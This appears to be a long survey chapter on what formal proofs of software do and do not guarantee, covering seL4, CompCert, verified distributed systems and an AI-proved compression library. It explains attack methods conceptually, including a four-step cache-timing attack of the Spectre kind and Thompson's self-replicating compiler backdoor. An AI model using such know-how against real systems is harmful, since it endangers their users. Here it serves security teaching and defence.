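Two of these assumptions were false in verified configurations. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (July 2026) describes a crash on 32-bit Arm. A program could ask for cache maintenance on a page it had already removed from its address space. The kernel did not check for this, and the operation caused a fault that crashed the whole system. Every earlier version had the problem. A program needed certain rights to trigger it. The project's two standard system-building frameworks do not give components those rights, but a system built another way might.

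The same release fixed a mistake in switching between programs that could let one guest operating system overwrite another's value in a register called PAR_EL1. On 64-bit Arm, the mistake dated back to version 9.0.0.

The Foundation states that nobody has found a functional-correctness defect in the verified code since 2009, despite hundreds of tests for every code change and more than a decade of deployment. It also acknowledges small defects in every class of unverified code. In the cache crash, the C code met its specification but lacked a check that the assumption about cache operations required. The crash is consistent with the Foundation's record only if the missing check counts as a failed assumption rather than a functional-correctness defect, though this distinction makes little difference to a user whose machine has crashed.

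These faults have led the developers to look more closely at code that the proofs do not cover. In *seL4 News*, the seL4 Foundation describes the next release, 17.0.0, as partly the result of an audit of such code in verified configurations, and thanks the AI company Anthropic for reporting a number of the issues.

### Which versions of seL4 have which proofs

Only particular builds of seL4, for particular processors, are verified. Andronick warns in *V ⋁ ¬V?* that a downloaded copy of seL4 is not necessarily verified, and that building on a verified configuration does not make the whole system verified. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with the results announced in 2026. MCS (mixed-criticality systems) is a version of seL4 that limits how much processor time each task can use.

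| Processor and configuration | C code meets specification | Integrity and confidentiality | Binary checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm (Sabre Lite board) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 32-bit Arm with virtualisation | Yes | No | No |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Yes, completed in 2026 | Not listed |
| 64-bit RISC-V | Yes | Yes | Sources differ |
| 64-bit RISC-V with MCS | Yes, completed in 2026 | No | No |
| 64-bit x86 | Yes, without the fast path | No | No |
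| Any processor using several cores | No | No | No |

The fast path is a separate, optimised route through the kernel for common messages. The configurations list does not mention a binary check for RISC-V, although Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project* claims one. A 32-bit Arm board has the most complete set of proofs, and the cache crash also occurred on 32-bit Arm builds of that type. The seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* schedules its multicore project, which runs a separate copy of the kernel on each core, to end in the third quarter of 2028.

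Outside these configurations, seL4 has the kinds of bugs common in C programs. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024) fixed a null-pointer crash, a kind of error the proof rules out, in an unverified multicore build. The July 2026 release fixed a more serious bug on x86 that let a malicious guest system and the program managing it together run arbitrary code in the kernel.

### Spectre and Meltdown

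The confidentiality theorem covers only the ways of passing information that appear in its model, and the model does not include time. A program that can measure how long an operation takes may be able to infer information that it did not get from the kernel. The Spectre and Meltdown attacks, which researchers disclosed in January 2018, use timing in this way.

To save time, a modern processor guesses which instructions come next and starts on them early. If it guesses wrong, it discards the results, and registers and memory look as if nothing had happened. But the data it fetched on the way stays in the cache, where later reads of it are faster. An attacker can exploit this in four steps:

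1. He prepares a table of 256 widely spaced entries and makes sure that none of them is in the cache.
2. He gets the processor to read a secret byte early, for example one with the value 83, and to use it to look up entry 83 of the table.
3. The processor discovers that the read should not have happened and discards the result.
4. He times a read of each entry. Entry 83 comes back fastest, so the secret byte is 83.

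In Meltdown, the attacker's own program reads kernel memory directly, on processors that start using the data before enforcing the permission check. In Spectre, the attacker trains the processor's predictions so that the victim's code runs past a check that would normally stop it. The seL4 proof shows, for instance, that the kernel, executed as written, never reads beyond the end of an array. Spectre can still make the processor perform such a read temporarily.

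None of this contradicts the theorems. In the model, the processor executes one instruction after another, a discarded read leaves no trace, and no instruction takes longer than another, so the model cannot express step 4. Functional correctness and integrity still hold because the attacks read data without changing it. The Foundation acknowledges that its hardware model does not capture every channel. Users who need secrecy on a shared processor therefore cannot rely on the confidentiality proof alone.

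Researchers at the University of New South Wales are working on a remedy called time protection. *Clearing roadblocks to Time Protection verification for seL4* (Sison, 2026) explains that memory protection is not enough because accessing memory changes the state of the cache. A kernel can reduce the leak by giving programs separate parts of the cache and clearing whatever they must share before it switches between them. Proving that this works requires modelling hardware state that processor descriptions usually leave out, and the proof is unfinished.

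### Rutkowska's objection

Security researcher Joanna Rutkowska raised the general problem eight years before Spectre. She was developing Qubes, an operating system that isolates programs in separate virtual machines, and readers had asked why she didn't build it on a verified microkernel. In *On Formally Verified Microkernels (and on attacking them)*, Rutkowska (2010) replied that "we trust the hardware" excludes some attacks that arrive over the network, although it sounds as though it excludes only attackers with physical access to the machine.

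In her example, an attacker exploits a flaw in a network card's software to replace the card's firmware, the built-in program that controls the card, so that his code survives a restart. At the next start, the new firmware attacks Intel's trusted-boot mechanism, which is supposed to ensure that the right system loads, and the attacker gains control of the kernel. Her team had already demonstrated an attack on that mechanism. A proof about the kernel's C code would not prevent this attack. She also doubted that anyone could model a whole PC chipset, with its hundreds of configuration registers, before the manufacturer replaced it.

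Gerwin Klein, who led the seL4 proof, replied in the comments and agreed with most of this. The verified version was for embedded Arm devices, whose builders control what gets plugged in and can arrange a trusted boot. He wrote that anything with direct access to memory on such a device needs as much assurance as the processor and the kernel. He also said the project did not claim to have proved security. Rutkowska quoted a promise of "strong security guarantees" by mathematical proof from the project's website, and the team changed the text.

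Another commenter, who had worked in Klein's research group, objected that the attack would work equally well against an unverified kernel. That is true, so the example gives no reason to prefer an unverified kernel. But Rutkowska was complaining about what people believed they were getting, and she was right about that. She also said that a verified kernel without an IOMMU, power management and support for several processors would be an "academic toy". In 2026 the proofs still leave out the IOMMU and multicore builds, but seL4's use in commercial electric cars makes the word "toy" hard to justify.

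Firmware remains a weak point. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws in macOS* (2026) describes a flaw in the update process of Caliptra, a component that chips use to check firmware before running it. The flaw could have let Caliptra itself run unchecked firmware.

### A helicopter under attack

Most software will never have a proof, so a verified kernel is useful in practice for containing unverified code. Klein gave the example of a device that connects one terminal to either of two secret networks and must never pass information between them. Each connection runs through its own copy of Linux, which is about a million lines of untrusted code. When the user changes networks, a trusted manager of about 2,000 lines destroys that copy, clears the network cards and starts a new copy of Linux. The argument for secrecy depends on the kernel, the manager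 and the system being set up correctly, but not on Linux.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tried this approach on aircraft in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme. Boeing engineers rebuilt the mission computer of the Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly itself, around the verified seL4 kernel. The camera software and the Linux system it ran on had no proof. The engineers confined them to a virtual machine, which the kernel kept apart from the flight-critical software.

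In 2015, DARPA let professional attackers start from inside the unverified part of the helicopter's software. *Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed* (Kevin Hartnett, *Quanta Magazine*, 2016) says that they had six weeks and more access than a real enemy could expect, but failed to break out and disrupt the helicopter's operation. During a flight test in February 2017, malicious camera software and a virus from an infected USB stick attacked the mission computer. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2018) reports that the attack compromised some subsystems but did not affect the safe operation of the aircraft.

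DARPA later invited hackers at the 2021 DEF CON security conference to "steal this drone", and Heiser reports that nobody compromised its seL4-based system. Trials like these are valuable because they test the hardware, the boot code and the way engineers divided up the system, all of which the kernel proof takes for granted. But a few weeks of attacks could easily miss a fault like the one in PAR_EL1, which required precise timing and went unfixed for years.

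## CompCert: a compiler with a proof

The seL4 team checks GCC's output again for each build it verifies. Xavier Leroy and his colleagues at INRIA, a French research institute, instead proved a compiler correct once, for every program it accepts. Their compiler, CompCert, translates almost all of C into assembly code for ARM, PowerPC, RISC-V and x86 processors. Leroy's *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* describes an early version that handled less of C and supported only PowerPC. That version took 42,000 lines of Rocq and about three person-years. In a small set of benchmarks, the programs it compiled ran on average 12% slower than those compiled by GCC at optimisation level 2.

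### The theorem

Let S be a source program, C the assembly code that CompCert produces from it, and B an observable behaviour. S ⇓ B means that S can run with behaviour B. The theorem is:

If Comp(S) = OK(C) and S is safe, then for every B, C ⇓ B implies S ⇓ B.

If compilation succeeds and the source program has no undefined behaviour, the compiled program can do only what the source program allows.

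The condition Comp(S) = OK(C) means that the compiler produced C without reporting an error. Leroy points out that a compiler that rejected every program would also satisfy the theorem, so people have to test whether CompCert accepts the programs they need.

A program is safe if no run of it has undefined behaviour, such as reading outside an array. Neither the C standard nor the theorem restricts what happens after undefined behaviour. The faulty binary search, written in C, is unsafe for very long lists. Unlike the C standard, CompCert's model of C gives the overflowing sum a definite value, but the program then reads outside the array. Someone has to show separately that S is safe, for instance with a proof about the source code.

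The implication runs from C to S because the standard often permits several outcomes. For example, it lets a compiler choose the evaluation order of a function's arguments, so C may have fewer behaviours than S but no new ones. A proof that every behaviour of S meets a specification therefore holds for C too.

CompCert's *Context and motivations* defines observable behaviour as the program's input and output, its accesses to variables that may represent hardware devices, and whether and how it ends. This definition excludes running time and memory use, so compiled code that leaks a password through its timing can still satisfy the theorem.

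Leroy proved the implication in the other direction, that if S ⇓ B and B is not undefined, then C ⇓ B. He had restricted both languages so that a program has exactly one behaviour once its inputs are fixed. If S is safe, C must therefore have the same behaviour as S, so the two versions of the implication are equivalent. His version is easier to prove because he could follow the execution of S step by step and show that C matches it, using a relation between states much like R in the seL4 proof. He did this separately for each of the compiler's 14 passes.

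Some of CompCert's algorithms did not need a proof because proved code checked their results. One example is register allocation, which decides which of a program's many temporary values share the processor's few registers. Two values that the program needs at the same time must not share one. CompCert's method for finding a good assignment is hard to prove correct, so it ran as unproved OCaml code. A proved checker then stopped the compilation if the assignment put conflicting values in the same place. A bug in the search could therefore slow the compiled program down or make compilation fail, but it couldn't produce a wrong program.

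### Six CPU-years of random programs

Yang, Chen and colleagues spent three years testing CompCert and ten other compilers with Csmith, a program that generates random C programs (*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, 2011). A test program with undefined behaviour could give different results under two correct compilers, so most of the work in building Csmith went into avoiding such programs. Csmith builds a program piece by piece, choosing each construct at random from a grammar. It tracks what every pointer may point to, discards any piece that could be unsafe, and wraps arithmetic in functions that guard against overflow. Each program ends by printing a checksum of its global variables. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the executables and compared the checksums. They suspected a bug in any compiler whose checksum differed from the majority's.

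This is N-version voting used to find faults, and it would miss a mistake that all the compilers shared. Knight and Leveson's experiment suggests that this could happen, but Yang and colleagues never saw even two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong output. They suspected this was because most compiler bugs lie in passes that work on a compiler's internal representation of the program, which differs widely between compilers.

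"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the other major open-source compiler. Every compiler tested, including CompCert, silently produced wrong code for some valid program. 23 of the GCC and LLVM bugs appeared even with optimisation turned off.

CompCert had six silent wrong-code bugs, all in the unverified front end, which reads the C text and prepares it for the proved passes. One affected the expression `-1 <= (1 && x)`. The part in brackets is 0 or 1, so the result should be 1. CompCert 1.6 returned 0 because the front end treated the comparison as unsigned, which turns −1 into 4,294,967,295, and the proved passes preserved that error.

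Two more bugs occurred because the model of PowerPC omitted a limit on the size of an instruction's offset. CompCert generated an instruction with an offset of −44,432, but the instruction's 16-bit offset field cannot hold a value below −32,768. The assembler, which turns assembly code into machine code, rejected the instruction, so the bugs did not produce a wrong program.

The researchers then ran Csmith for about six CPU-years on the version of CompCert under development in early 2011 and found no case where it generated wrong code. Every other compiler they tested had bugs in its middle passes, but they found none in CompCert's. This is strong evidence that CompCert correctly compiles the constructs Csmith generated, which at the time did not include floating-point numbers, strings, unions, recursion or function pointers.

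Partly in response to the bug reports, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to C's implicit conversions between integer types. The CompCert project's news page lists a verified parser in 2014, a verified type checker in 2015, a formal treatment of separately compiled files in 2016 and verified bit fields in 2021. Bugs still turn up in the unverified parts. The notes for version 3.17 (February 2026), reprinted in NewReleases' *github AbsInt/CompCert v3.17*, list fixes to the front end's handling of `switch` statements and to its compile-time arithmetic. A month later, CompCert was qualified for an avionics computer on ATR 42 and 72 aircraft, and developers of critical avionics software could for the first time count their use of it towards certification.

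### What CompCert's users still have to trust

Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, searched the official compiler and two variants for places where an error could lead to wrong code. The table follows the order in which a program passes through the compiler, with the tools that build CompCert at the end.

| Part | What it has to do correctly | Example of a fault |
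|---|---|---|
| Preprocessor and unverified parts of the front end | Turn C text into the program that the theorem calls S | Reserved 3 bytes for an array that should have had 4 |
| Model of C | Match the standard and what programmers expect | Writing a bit field in an uninitialised variable gave an undefined value |
| Expansion of pseudo-instructions | Replace each with real instructions | Wrong code for memory copies |
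| Printing of assembly code | Write down the instruction that the compiler chose | Some multiply-add operands in the wrong order |
| Assembler and linker | Turn assembly text into a working executable | None reported |
| Libraries and other compilers' code | Follow the same conventions for passing values | None reported |
| Rocq and the axioms | Accept only valid proofs | None known to affect CompCert |
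| Extraction and the OCaml compiler | Turn the proved functions into a running compiler | None known to cause wrong code |

CompCert's model of C matters most to people who prove properties of their source code with another tool, because that tool has its own model of C, which may differ from CompCert's. Gernot Heiser of seL4 gave this as a reason for checking GCC's output instead of using CompCert.

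Extraction is necessary because the proof is about functions written in Rocq's language. Rocq's extractor removes the proofs and prints the functions as OCaml code, and the OCaml compiler compiles this code and some handwritten parts into the CompCert that people run. Rocq's types are richer than OCaml's, so OCaml would reject some correct functions. In those places, the extractor inserts a command that switches off the type check. A faulty extractor could therefore produce a compiler that differs from the proved one. Monniaux and Boulmé think an extractor bug would be unlikely to yield code that compiles, passes its tests and is still subtly wrong. But they note that CompCert may be the only major project using the extractor, so it gets little testing elsewhere. According to *QED at Large* (2020), the MetaCoq project is working towards a verified extractor.

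The axioms are statements that Rocq accepts without proof. Three are ordinary principles of logic that logicians have shown to be consistent with Rocq. Others declare only that an external OCaml function exists and has a certain type. CompCert has no axioms stating that such a function behaves correctly, since assuming this would defeat the purpose of the proof.

A smaller risk is that an OCaml function, unlike a Rocq function, can return different outputs when called twice with the same input, for example by keeping a counter. Monniaux and Boulmé give an example in which the two results can be proved equal in Rocq but differ in the extracted program. CompCert's register allocator keeps some values between calls. This would cause harm only if CompCert ran the allocator twice on the same input and relied on getting the same answer, which they consider unlikely.

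They found no bug in the verified parts and none caused by axioms or extraction. Most bugs were in the last stage, where OCaml code expands and prints instructions, and they had ordinary causes such as too many cases and too little testing. They observe that academics nevertheless give much of their attention to axioms and the extractor. This is the same mistake as improving the proof kernel and neglecting the image code in the earlier numerical example.

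### A fault in copying memory

CompCert's assembly language contains pseudo-instructions, which stand for several real ones. One of them copies a block of memory from the address in register r1, say, to the address in register r2. In the formal model, it does exactly that in a single step. After the last proved pass, OCaml code replaces it with real instructions. These move data through a spare register, which the OCaml code has to choose. Suppose it chooses r2 by mistake:

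```
load  r2, [r1]     read the data at address r1 into r2
store r2, [r2]     write r2 to the address in r2
```

The first line overwrites the destination address with the data. The second then treats the data as an address and writes to the wrong place. Both instructions are valid, so the assembler accepts them. The theorem is still true because it is about the single pseudo-instruction. Nobody has proved that these two lines do the same thing as that pseudo-instruction.

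Monniaux and Boulmé report a real bug of this kind. The code incorrectly checked whether two registers were the same, so CompCert generated incorrect memory copies for four processor families without any error message. They suggested distinguishing the cases in proved code, so that each pseudo-instruction would have only one fixed expansion.

Framatome, a nuclear engineering company, uses CompCert for systems that shut down reactors. Its engineers specify these systems as diagrams of connected blocks, which one program translates into C. A second program, which shares no code with the first, checks that every block and connection is present and that the blocks run in a valid order. CompCert then compiles the C code. Berard and Kreckel (2026), in *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform*, found that this code contains long runs of memory copies, which CompCert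 compiled inefficiently. CompCert expanded these copies with unproved OCaml code, which would have been risky to optimise. They instead wrote an expansion with a proof, and a way to merge neighbouring copies, in a variant called Chamois-CompCert. For memory copies, the change makes the compiled code more efficient and the trusted base smaller.

### A compiler that hides a change in itself

Monniaux and Boulmé were judging how likely an accidental failure is, but an attacker could target the OCaml compiler precisely because nobody expects it to fail.

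Paul Karger and Roger Schell described such an attack in 1974, in a security evaluation of the Multics operating system, and Ken Thompson made it famous in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Many compilers are written in their own language, so an existing copy of the compiler has to compile each new one. The attacker makes two changes to the executable of one copy. The first makes it add a secret password when it compiles a login program, for example. The second makes it insert both changes when it compiles the compiler's own source code. The attacker can then leave the source code clean, so reading it won't reveal the attack, and recompiling it with the corrupted copy will produce another corrupted copy.

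A corrupted OCaml compiler could recognise CompCert's code and build a CompCert that inserts a secret password into login programs, even though every theorem about the Rocq functions would still be true.

*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) presents a test for this attack. In the simplest case, the test requires an executable A, the source code from which A supposedly compiled itself, and an unrelated compiler, T.

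1. Compile the source with T. The result, X, will consist of different machine code from A, because T translates differently, but it should behave as the source prescribes.
2. Compile the same source with X, which gives Y.
3. Compare Y with A, bit by bit.

If A has no hidden change, A and X are two translations of the same compiler, so they produce identical output from the same source. A's output is another copy of A and X's output is Y, so A and Y must match. If A does have a hidden change, neither X nor Y contains it.

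T has to compile this particular source correctly, and the compiler being checked must always give the same output for the same input. T can be slow, because its output only has to run once. An ordinary bug in T will probably cause a mismatch and a false alarm. To cause a false match, T would have to insert the attacker's exact change while compiling clean source, so accidental bugs shared by both compilers matter less than in N-version programming. An attacker would need to have corrupted both compilers in compatible ways.

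Wheeler proved that, under his assumptions, a match means that the executable corresponds to its source. He also tried the test on four compilers, including GCC and a small, deliberately corrupted Lisp compiler. A match doesn't show that the source itself is free of bugs or plainly visible attacks, so CompCert's proof and Wheeler's test are complementary.

### Compiling inside the proof assistant

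The developers of CakeML, a dialect of the programming language ML, removed the outside compiler. They defined their compiler as a mathematical function in the proof assistant HOL4 and proved it correct. *Computational Logic* (2017) explains that they then wrote the same algorithm as a CakeML program and had HOL4 compile that program to x86 machine code. This produced a compiler binary with a proof that it generates correct code. Because they built it without an extractor or the OCaml compiler, a corrupted OCaml compiler could not have added anything to it.

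HOL4 is itself a program that another ML compiler has to translate. If that compiler were corrupted, it could make HOL4 accept a false theorem about CakeML's machine code. Running HOL4 on CakeML would remove this dependency, but *Metamath Zero* (2019) reports that CakeML did not support enough of ML for that. The CakeML team had written a simpler proof kernel, Candle, that ran on CakeML, but it could not handle many of the techniques used in the compiler's own proof.

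Monniaux and Boulmé are not convinced that generating code directly from a proof assistant is safer than going through OCaml. Such a generator still depends on accurate models of the processor and the conventions for calling other code, where they found most of CompCert's problems. OCaml also has far more users to expose its mistakes than such a generator. Their argument is persuasive for accidental faults, but heavy use offers little protection against a deliberately hidden attack.

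Other languages can reuse CakeML's proofs. *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025) describes a verified compiler for Pancake, a language for device drivers. This compiler passes its output to the later stages of the CakeML compiler. Its correctness theorem guarantees that the source program and the machine code perform exactly the same input and output, provided that the machine code has enough stack space (the memory that holds data for function calls in progress). A driver's developers have to establish separately that there is enough.

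## Three distributed systems and a compression library: where testing found the bugs

A distributed system runs on several computers that exchange messages over a network. Many such systems keep a copy of the same data, called a replica, on every computer, so that the service survives if one of them crashes. The replicas have to apply clients' requests in the same order, which they agree on by following a protocol such as Paxos or Raft. Messages may arrive late, twice or never, and a replica may crash at any point. There are far too many possible sequences of events to test them all, so protocols are an attractive target for proof.

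In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues looked for bugs in three research systems with machine-checked proofs. IronFleet uses a form of Paxos, and Verdi uses Raft. Both aim for linearizability, which means clients should see the same results as if a single server handled one request at a time. Chapar stores values under names and aims for causal consistency, a weaker property under which anyone who can see an effect can also see its cause.

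Verified code can't send a packet or write a file by itself. In each system it calls a shim, a thin, mostly unverified layer of code that makes these requests to the operating system. The proof assumes that the shim behaves in a certain way.

### Sixteen bugs

Fonseca and colleagues read the code and specifications, listed the assumptions they found and tried to break them. They also built a fuzzer, a program that generates many inputs or conditions to try to make another program fail. It duplicated and reordered packets, cut disk writes short and returned unexpected errors, as real networks and disks may do. Whenever they found a bug in one system, they looked for it in the other two.

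They found 16 bugs:

| System | Specification | Verification tools | Shim | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet | 1 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Verdi | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Chapar | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 2 | 3 | 11 | 16 |

The three systems have between 20,000 and 54,000 lines of code each, but the components at the boundary between verified and unverified code typically have only a few hundred. Almost all the bugs were in these components. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no bugs in its shim.

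### A packet that arrives twice

Nine of the 11 shim bugs made servers crash or hang. One that instead gave clients wrong answers was in Chapar, whose servers send each other updates over UDP, a network protocol that may lose, repeat or reorder packets. Chapar's algorithm assumes a reliable network. Fonseca and colleagues broke its guarantee as follows:

1. Client A stores "NA" under the name `key`, then replaces it with "Request".
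2. Client B reads "Request" and responds by storing "Reply" under `key-effect`.
3. The network delivers A's first update a second time. The receiving server checks that it already has everything this update depends on. It does, so it applies the update again, and `key` goes back to "NA".
4. Client C reads "Reply" under `key-effect` but finds "NA" under `key`. C can see the effect but not its cause.

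Chapar's developers replied that causal consistency holds if the network behaves as they modeled it. That is correct, but they had chosen UDP, which does not behave that way. They suggested several repairs, including switching away from UDP.

Verdi's server used spaces and line breaks to separate commands but didn't check whether a client's data contained any. A client could therefore hide a second command inside the first. The server then sent two answers where the client expected one, and each later request received the answer to the one before. Another bug could lose data. The server erased its old snapshot (a saved copy of its state) before the new one was safely on disk, so a crash between the two steps left it with neither.

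One Verdi bug, which the paper classifies as a shim bug, crashed code that Rocq had generated from a verified function. When a replica has been offline, the leader has to send it the log entries it missed. The function that collects them calls itself once per entry, and each unfinished call uses stack memory. If the replica had missed more than 500,000 requests, the leader ran out of stack and crashed. The recovering replica could then ask the next leader for the same entries and crash that one too, until the whole service was down. The function returns the right list in the formal model, where memory is unlimited.

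### A server that may count twice

A client that gets no reply can't tell whether the network lost its request or the server's reply, so it sends the request again. If the request was to add one to a counter and the server has already done so, the server must recognise the repeat and not add one again. Programmers call this exactly-once semantics, and IronFleet's server implemented it.

IronFleet's specification, however, did not require the server to recognise repeated requests. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of the server so that it no longer did so, and it still passed verification. They then combined IronFleet's specification with the specification of its example program, a counter, and proved in Dafny, IronFleet's verification language, that a single request could leave the counter at any value.

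The developers knew about the omission and did not consider it a bug, because linearizability as they understood it does not include exactly-once semantics. They added a comment to the code to say so. But a programmer who thought linearizability did include exactly-once semantics could build a payment service on IronFleet and rely on a guarantee that nobody had proved. Fonseca and colleagues admit that they did not notice the omission at first.

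The seven-line change led to a general method called negative testing. A tool disables random pieces of a verified program and runs the verifier again. If the program still passes, the specification may not require what the disabled pieces did.

### A prover that never started

Dafny turns the claims it has to prove into formulas for the SMT solver Z3. IronFleet's build tool, NuBuild, ran Dafny on each source file, read the messages Dafny printed, and built the program if they reported no errors.

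The copy of the Z3 solver that came with IronFleet was a 64-bit program packaged with 32-bit libraries, so it crashed on starting. Dafny then printed its usual summary, followed by a message that the solver had crashed. The summary counted only errors that the solver had found, so it showed zero. NuBuild stopped reading after the summary, recorded zero errors and built the program. In this state it accepted any program, including one that asserted that false is true.

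The mismatched libraries would have affected everyone with that copy, but Z3 can also crash for temporary reasons, such as a lack of memory. NuBuild could spread its work over many machines, and one of them could then fail occasionally without anyone noticing. The fix was to check for the two messages in the opposite order.

This bug was in how another program read the result. A similar bug, in which Dafny reported success after a user had interrupted it, was also outside the part of the verifier that reasons about proofs. A smaller or better-checked proof kernel would not have prevented either bug.

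### No bugs in the protocols

Fonseca and colleagues searched for mistakes in the protocols for more than eight months and found none. They attribute this to redundancy, since a verified component can violate its specified behaviour only if its developers make one mistake in the code and another in the specification or tools that hides it. The explanation is plausible, though the NuBuild bug shows that a single mistake in the tools can hide any mistake in the code.

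For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues went through a year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems: LogCabin, ZooKeeper, etcd and Cassandra. Of the 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals with those of the verified systems, because the unverified ones have far more features and users, but the breakdown is still informative. Storage on individual machines accounted for 230 bugs and management tools for 160, which together make up about 70% of the total, while protocols account for about 2%. Proving the protocol correct removes errors that experienced teams still make after decades of study and that could corrupt every copy of the data, but most of the bugs that users of such systems report are elsewhere.

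In *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a mailing-list message about the paper, Jones (2017) objected that this was the wrong comparison and argued for asking which technique produces the most reliable software for a given amount of resources. The study doesn't make that comparison, but it recommends spending some of the resources on testing the unverified parts. The test kit developed in the study detects 13 of the 16 bugs without testing any verified code.

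### A compression library that an AI system proved

The effort needed to prove some programs correct has since fallen sharply. seL4's proof took about 20 person-years, whereas an AI system took about a week to produce the 32,000-line proof of a compression library called lean-zip, according to Pant (2026), in *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs*.

lean-zip is a version in Lean of zlib, a C library that a great many programs use to compress data. *When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?* (de Moura, 2026), by Lean's chief architect, describes how Kim Morrison of the organisation that develops Lean gave the job to Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose AI model. With little human guidance, Claude wrote a readable Lean implementation, ran it against zlib's existing tests until it passed, and then stated and proved theorems about it. The most important one, the round-trip theorem,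 says:

For every sequence of bytes d shorter than 2³⁰ bytes (1 GiB), and every compression level, decompress(compress(d, level)) succeeds and returns d.

De Moura explains that the size limit bounds the "fuel" in Claude's proof and has nothing to do with compression. Fuel is a counter that a function uses up as it runs. It makes it easy to show that the function stops, but the proof must then show that the counter never runs out too early. He expects a human engineer would have removed the limit. By June 2026, slides on Lean's website showed a version without it, in which the caller sets a maximum output size and the theorem covers data up to that size. The limit is written into the original theorem, unlike the one on Java's binary search, but Pant notes that the plain-language requirement leaves it out.

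### A compressor that does nothing

A reader can do negative testing on this theorem with pencil and paper, by checking whether it holds for a library that is clearly wrong. If the compressor and decompressor both return their input unchanged, decompressing the compressed data returns the original at every compression level and every size, so the theorem holds. But this library never makes a file smaller, and it can't read any file produced by zlib.

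The theorem relates lean-zip's compressor and decompressor to each other but not to DEFLATE, the format that both are supposed to use. *DEFLATE Compressed Data Format Specification* (Deutsch, 1996) defines the format as a combination of LZ77, which replaces a repeated passage with a reference to its earlier occurrence, and Huffman coding, which gives common symbols shorter codes than rare ones. A programmer could easily misread a detail of the specification, such as the order in which the bits of a code go into a byte. If the compressor and decompressor shared the same mistake, they would work together but fail with every other program's files.

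De Moura also mentions lean-zip theorems about round trips for raw DEFLATE data and for gzip, another file format built on DEFLATE, but the copying functions would satisfy those as well. Other proofs cover parts of the library, including Huffman coding and a checksum, and these can exclude some wrong implementations. However, De Moura mentions no theorem stating that the decompressor follows the DEFLATE standard. His evidence that lean-zip is equivalent to zlib is the test suite, which is good evidence only for the files it contains.

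A stronger theorem is possible. Senjak (2018) translated the DEFLATE standard itself into a formal specification in Rocq, and also proved that a compression algorithm was the inverse of the decompression algorithm. Nobody can prove that a translation from English is right, so Senjak tested it. Nayuki points out in *Unspecified edge cases in the DEFLATE standard* that the standard mainly specifies decompression, and any compressed data that decompresses to the right result is compliant. So once a decompressor is known to follow the standard, a round-trip theorem shows that the compressor's output does too. Even then, a compressor could follow the standard and satisfy the round-trip theorem without saving any space, because DEFLATE allows uncompressed blocks, so how well it compresses has to be measured.

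Theorems about a format's details may no longer take much work to prove. ImperialViolet's *We have proof automation now* (2026) describes a decompressor written in Lean for Zstandard, a newer format whose decoder moves through a table of states. Language models proved, among other things, that the table has the right size, that each symbol has as many states as its probability requires, and that every step leads to a valid state. This took them about 20 minutes, though they had to change the code that builds the table. A function that only copies its input has no such table, so it could not satisfy these theorems.

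### A hundred million attempts to break it

For *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (Gopinathan, 2026), Kiran Gopinathan had another Claude agent attack lean-zip. Gopinathan first removed the theorems, the documentation and an optional connection to the original C library so the agent would not discover that the code was verified and give up early.

The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours, testing lean-zip's compression and its unpacking of ZIP, gzip, raw DEFLATE and tar files. It also built versions of the program that report invalid memory accesses and other undefined behaviour, and wrote 48 malicious files by hand, modelled on known flaws in zlib. After 105,823,818 executions, the agent had found no memory faults in lean-zip's Lean code, but it had found two other bugs.

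The first was in code that reads ZIP archives. An archive's header gives the compressed size of each file inside it. Lean-zip passed this number to the function that reads the data, which tried to reserve that much memory. The header in a 156-byte archive could give a size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes), and the program crashed for lack of memory. An attacker could use such an archive to shut down a service that unpacks them. The ordinary `unzip` program avoids this by comparing the size in the header with the real size of the archive. Lean-zip's archive code had no theorems about it, even before Gopinathan removed the theorems about other parts of the library.

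The second bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that handles memory and files for compiled Lean programs. To store an array of n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes, the first 24 of them for a header. It computes the sum in 64-bit arithmetic, which wraps around at 2⁶⁴. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest possible value, then

24 + (2⁶⁴ − 1) = 2⁶⁴ + 23, which wraps to 23.

The runtime reserves 23 bytes, too few even for the header. The function that reads from the file still uses a limit of 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, so it copies in whatever the file contains, starting after the header and therefore outside the reserved space. This is a buffer overflow, which an attacker can sometimes use to take control of a program. It is caused by a sum that wrapped around, the same fault as in Java's binary search.

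A 156-byte ZIP file could also cause the overflow, because the archive code passed on the size it found in the header. Every version of Lean 4 up to then had the bug. A five-line program could reproduce it without lean-zip, and a fix was under way when Gopinathan reported the results.

De Moura argues that if each component has a proof against a shared specification, the combination is correct by construction. The archive code had no proof, so it is not a counterexample. The runtime overflow is harder to reconcile with his argument, because every compiled Lean program depends on the runtime, and even a system built entirely from verified Lean components would have contained the bug.

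### Whose bug was it?

Some readers objected to Gopinathan's title because it suggests that Lean accepted a false proof. Nobody had proved anything about the archive code, and the theorems do not describe the runtime. The article itself says that both bugs lay outside the proofs.

Gopinathan replied that users run the whole program. A user who loses money through a buffer overflow will not be consoled that the bug was in the language runtime, especially if the software was advertised as verified.

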